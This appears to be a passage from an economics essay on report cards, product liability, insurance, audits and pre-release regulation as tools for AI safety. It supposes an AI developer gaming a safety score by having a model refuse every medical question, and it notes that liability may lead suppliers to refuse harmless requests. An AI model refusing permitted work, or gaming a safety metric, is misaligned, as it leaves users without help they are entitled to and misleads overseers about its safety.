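A supplier can also improve its grade by choosing its customers. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of heart bypass patients by hospital and by surgeon. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2 percent risk of dying and 20 with a 15 percent risk. His expected death rate is 4.6 percent. If he turns away the 20 sickest patients, it falls to 2 percent, although he operates no better. The states adjusted their figures for patients' health, but surgeons often know things about patients that are not in the records.

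*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It covered everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. After the report cards, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. In a survey the paper cites, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

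The report cards did some good. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a larger proportion of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Earlier studies of New York also found dramatic improvements in care, but they counted only patients who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run, but did not study whether hospitals improved over a longer period.

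An AI developer could respond similarly to a published safety score. If the score counts only harmful medical answers, a model that refuses every medical question gets full marks without helping anyone. Counting needless refusals as well would prevent this, but the developer could still train the model on questions that resemble the test.

### Labels and rules for connected devices

Governments have tried both labels and minimum standards for internet-connected devices. Singapore has had a four-level security label since 2020, and the US Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary label in 2024. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of consumer devices that all share one default password and required makers to state how long they will supply security updates. A European Union law adopted in 2024 gave makers until December 2027 to meet most of its security requirements.

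A label does little about harm to strangers. The hijacked camera costs its owner $5 and a website $50, so if security costs the maker $8, the owner won't pay for it even with a trusted label. A rule that every camera must be secure prevents $55 of harm for $8. A ban on shared passwords is also easy to enforce because an inspector can check for one in minutes, though checking a camera for unknown flaws is harder.

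### Liability when buyers underestimate the risk

Liability for defective products takes two main forms. Under strict liability, the seller pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. One reason is that firms often have a motive to make their products safer even without liability, because unsafe products can lose them sales. The sharp fall in sales of recalled toys in 2007 supports this argument, but it is much weaker for rare failures, which customers struggle to trace to a supplier.

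In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1983) found that when buyers underestimate harm, the best liability rule depends on how much power sellers have over prices. To see why, suppose 200,000 people might each buy a heater, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $200. A heater costs $80 to make. An automatic cut-off adds $10 to the cost and lowers the expected harm to the owner from $32 to $20. Buyers ignore the harm completely.

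The table gives the total gain to buyers and sellers under each rule, after subtracting the harm. With two sellers, each chooses how many heaters to make, taking the other's output as given.

| Rule | Cut-off fitted? | Many competing sellers | Two sellers | One seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | $4.05 million | $3.60 million | $3.04 million |
| Negligence | Yes | $3.85 million | $3.91 million | $3.44 million |
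| No liability | No | $3.36 million | $3.84 million | $3.48 million |

Under strict liability, a heater costs its seller $110, including the expected compensation. Competition drives the price down to $110, so only people who value a heater at more than its full cost buy one. A single seller facing the same costs charges $155 and sells 45,000 heaters, half the ideal number.

Under a negligence rule, the seller fits the cut-off because paying $10 is cheaper than paying for accidents. Owners bear the remaining $20 of harm but overlook it, so they buy more heaters than they would if they knew the risk. Under competition, too many heaters are sold, since some buyers value a heater at less than its full cost. With a single seller, overlooking the harm raises sales to 55,000, which makes up for part of the shortage.

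With no liability, buyers won't pay for the cut-off, so the seller leaves it out. Sales rise further, and in this example, with only one seller, the extra sales are worth slightly more than the lost safety. That result depends on the cut-off being barely worth fitting. If the heater did $50 of harm without it, the gain under no liability would fall to $2.40 million and negligence would be clearly better. Polinsky and Rogerson claimed only that no liability may be the best rule if market power is large enough.

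This reasoning could apply to AI, where a few companies supply the leading models, but the case for light liability is much weaker if part of the harm falls on strangers. The reasoning treats extra sales as a benefit because it assumes that the harm falls on buyers and is less than what most of them gain. When strangers are also harmed, each extra sale adds harm that neither the buyer nor the seller bears.

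Full compensation also removes a buyer's reason to avoid a product that is unusually dangerous for him. Suppose a hair dye costs $20 to make and is worth $30 to any user. Its expected harm is $1 for most people and $50 for someone with an allergy. A person who knows about his allergy won't buy the dye if he bears the harm himself, but he will if the seller has to compensate him in full. Miceli, Segerson and Wang (2013), in *Products Liability When Consumers Vary in Their Susceptibility to Harm*, point out that sellers cannot tell such buyers apart, so buyers will choose correctly only if they bear their own harm. But if buyers also misjudge the risk, they need seller liability to give them an accurate signal of it, so a rule that fixes one problem makes the other worse. Business customers of AI developers are in a similar position, because a company that lets an agent make payments knows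 better than the developer how much a mistake would cost.

### Damage that exceeds the company's assets

Liability can deter a company too little when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets, even if that harm is far short of a worldwide catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $2 million a year. The spending would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. But because the company can't lose more than $100 million, it would save only $500,000 a year in expected damages, so it doesn't spend the money.

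Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would charge about $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the company would gain by spending the $2 million. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place. If it can't, it charges everyone the same premium, and the insured company has even less reason to be careful than before. An audit is useful because it gives the insurer this information, even if no customer reads it.

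Insurers also need their clients' losses not to happen all at once. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI agent's mistake, would expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the mistakes were unrelated, the bill would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the clients used the same model and a single flaw would affect them all at once, the expected bill would still be $10 million a year, but it would consist of a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $10 billion. If keeping that much money available cost 5 percent a year, the insurer would have to charge another $500 million a year.

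Even the 1 in 1,000 figure would be a guess for a new kind of failure, because an insurer has no past claims from which to estimate it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading developers, urges governments to decide quickly whether to grant insurers' requests for exclusions. It also recommends that governments buying AI systems require the developers to have explicit cover for AI-related risks.

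Customers often use products to harm other people. Hay and Spier (2004) show in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* that customers who can afford to pay for the harm they cause should bear it themselves. If customers are alike but have limited assets, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever they cannot. Under this rule, if a fraudster used a chatbot to steal $1 million and had only $10,000 left, the developer would owe the other $990,000. This would give the developer a reason to build safeguards even if no customer wanted them.

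A drawback of the rule is that the developer has to recover these payments from all its customers. Hay and Spier find that the rule distorts how much a manufacturer sells when the people who would pay most for the product are also the most likely to misuse it. In that case, harmless customers of an AI model who would pay only a little may drop out, while fraudsters stay.

### Certification and liability in a model of AI suppliers

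*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, compares these policies in a mathematical model of two AI suppliers. Each supplier chooses whether to offer an ordinary model or a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. A supplier of the reliable model can buy an accurate certificate of its reliability. Users who understand the certificate take the extra reliability into account, and everyone else judges by price and speed.

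Suppose the reliable model spares each user $10 worth of errors, costs $2 more per user to run, and is slower, which loses each user $1 in convenience. The net gain is $7 per user. But if only 30 percent of users understand the certificate, users on average see a benefit of only $3, which the extra running cost and the slowness cancel out. The reliable supplier therefore earns no more than the ordinary one and cannot recover any of the cost of building the model.

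If that cost is $1 for each user in the market, both suppliers keep the ordinary model, even though a market with one reliable supplier would be better by $2.50 per user. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Unlike the owners in Akerlof's used-car market, these suppliers choose not to create the better product.

Their formulas also show how much of each remedy would be needed. (These figures assume that users are fairly attached to their present supplier, which the model represents as a cost of up to $10 for using the other one.)

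| Policy | What it would take to escape the trap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer certificates | About 59 percent of users understand them | One reliable supplier |
| Liability of $3 per user for avoidable errors | No change in what users understand | One reliable supplier |
| Liability of $4 per user for avoidable errors | No change in what users understand | Two reliable suppliers |
| Ban on the ordinary model | Inspectors who can tell the models apart | Two reliable suppliers |

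Zhang and colleagues conclude that these policies are not interchangeable. Certificates work only when users understand them, so publishing more documents that few people can read will not help much. Liability does not depend on users' understanding, because it makes the ordinary model more expensive to supply. It is therefore most useful where errors cause large losses, are hard for users to notice and can be traced to a supplier.

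Whether a ban benefits society depends on how the model is used. When errors cost $10, having two reliable suppliers leaves society $5 better off per user, after the cost of building both models. If the same model is used mainly for brainstorming and better reliability would save each user only $4, the ban leaves society $1 worse off per user. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer standards for particular uses, such as legal research, over a single standard for all AI systems. They also suggest reducing the liability of suppliers that pass an audit, which would give suppliers a reason to seek certification even when customers ignore it.

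The preprint contains no data, and the certificates in its model are always true. The heart-surgery report cards suggest that suppliers would find ways to earn a certificate without becoming more reliable. The model may also understate buyers' ability to avoid bad systems, since people in the simulated AI market used even partial accuracy scores to avoid some of them. Because the harm falls only on users, the model cannot show what would protect anyone else.

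### Auditing the developer

Brundage and colleagues propose a way to assess safety that even a well-informed customer could not check. Auditors would get access to developers' confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on, much as accountants do with company finances. They would examine misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the security of models and user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

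The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. A label on a finished product would miss these models, as it would have missed the models that broke into Hugging Face.

Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all developers of leading models. They recommend the second level, which gives auditors more access and requires fewer assumptions, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

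Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also want auditors to return after a major release or a serious incident, and to monitor fast-changing parts of the system continuously.

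Auditors have financial reasons to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and would lose the contract if it failed the developer's systems. If wrongly passing them would cost it $10 million in lost business, but the public would find out only 5 percent of the time, the expected penalty is $500,000, which is less than the auditor would lose by failing them. Whoever judges the auditor then has the same difficulty noticing rare failures that the customer had. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, making staff wait before they move between auditors and developers, and creating a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in the market it would create.

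### Testing before release

Liability can also fail to deter a developer that is more optimistic than everyone else about its model's safety. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 million. The public thinks the model has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. The developer thinks the chance is 1 percent. Even if it had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay only $10 million, so it would release the model.

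Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charging for harm after it happens fails when a developer is too optimistic about the harm its system will cause. A regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. But an optimistic developer would still be too eager to run trials, because it expects them to end in a profitable release. To correct for that, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and the developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to lower the charge.

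They propose regulating the release directly. The regulator either lets the developer release the model or limits it to a trial with a set number of users, then uses the trial results to approve the model or make the developer withdraw it. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator began a similar scheme that let firms test new products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since followed. A rule like this would also end the race in the example from Choi and colleagues and leave both developers better off.

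This solution assumes that the regulator shares the public's beliefs and acts on them, and that withdrawing a model ends the harm. The second assumption fails for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. If the regulator is more pessimistic than the evidence justifies, direct control will keep useful products off the market.

### Entry, delay and misplaced trust

If an audit costs every developer $1 million, it costs a developer with 100 million customers one cent per customer, and a developer with 100,000 customers $10 per customer. Compulsory audits may therefore protect large companies from new rivals, and fewer rivals usually means higher prices. Zhang and colleagues note that heavy liability can also keep new suppliers out, and can lead existing ones to refuse harmless requests. Exempting small developers would help them, but it would also exempt any that have a dangerous model.

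Delay has a cost too. If a system would benefit its users by $2 million a day, a 90-day review costs them $180 million. A review that is certain to catch a flaw that would do $1 billion of harm is worth that delay only if the chance of such a flaw is above 18 percent. A shorter test that catches half the flaws may be better than a long one that catches them all.

Labels can also make people careless. Suppose ordinary heaters left plugged in overnight cause fires in 10 of every 100,000 homes each year, and unplugging them at night cuts that to 5. Certified heaters left plugged in cause fires in 8. If an owner who used to unplug her ordinary heater buys a certified one and, trusting the label, leaves it plugged in, her risk rises from 5 in 100,000 to 8. Similarly, a company might stop checking the payments its AI agent makes once the agent's developer has passed an audit, even if the auditors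 never tested payments.
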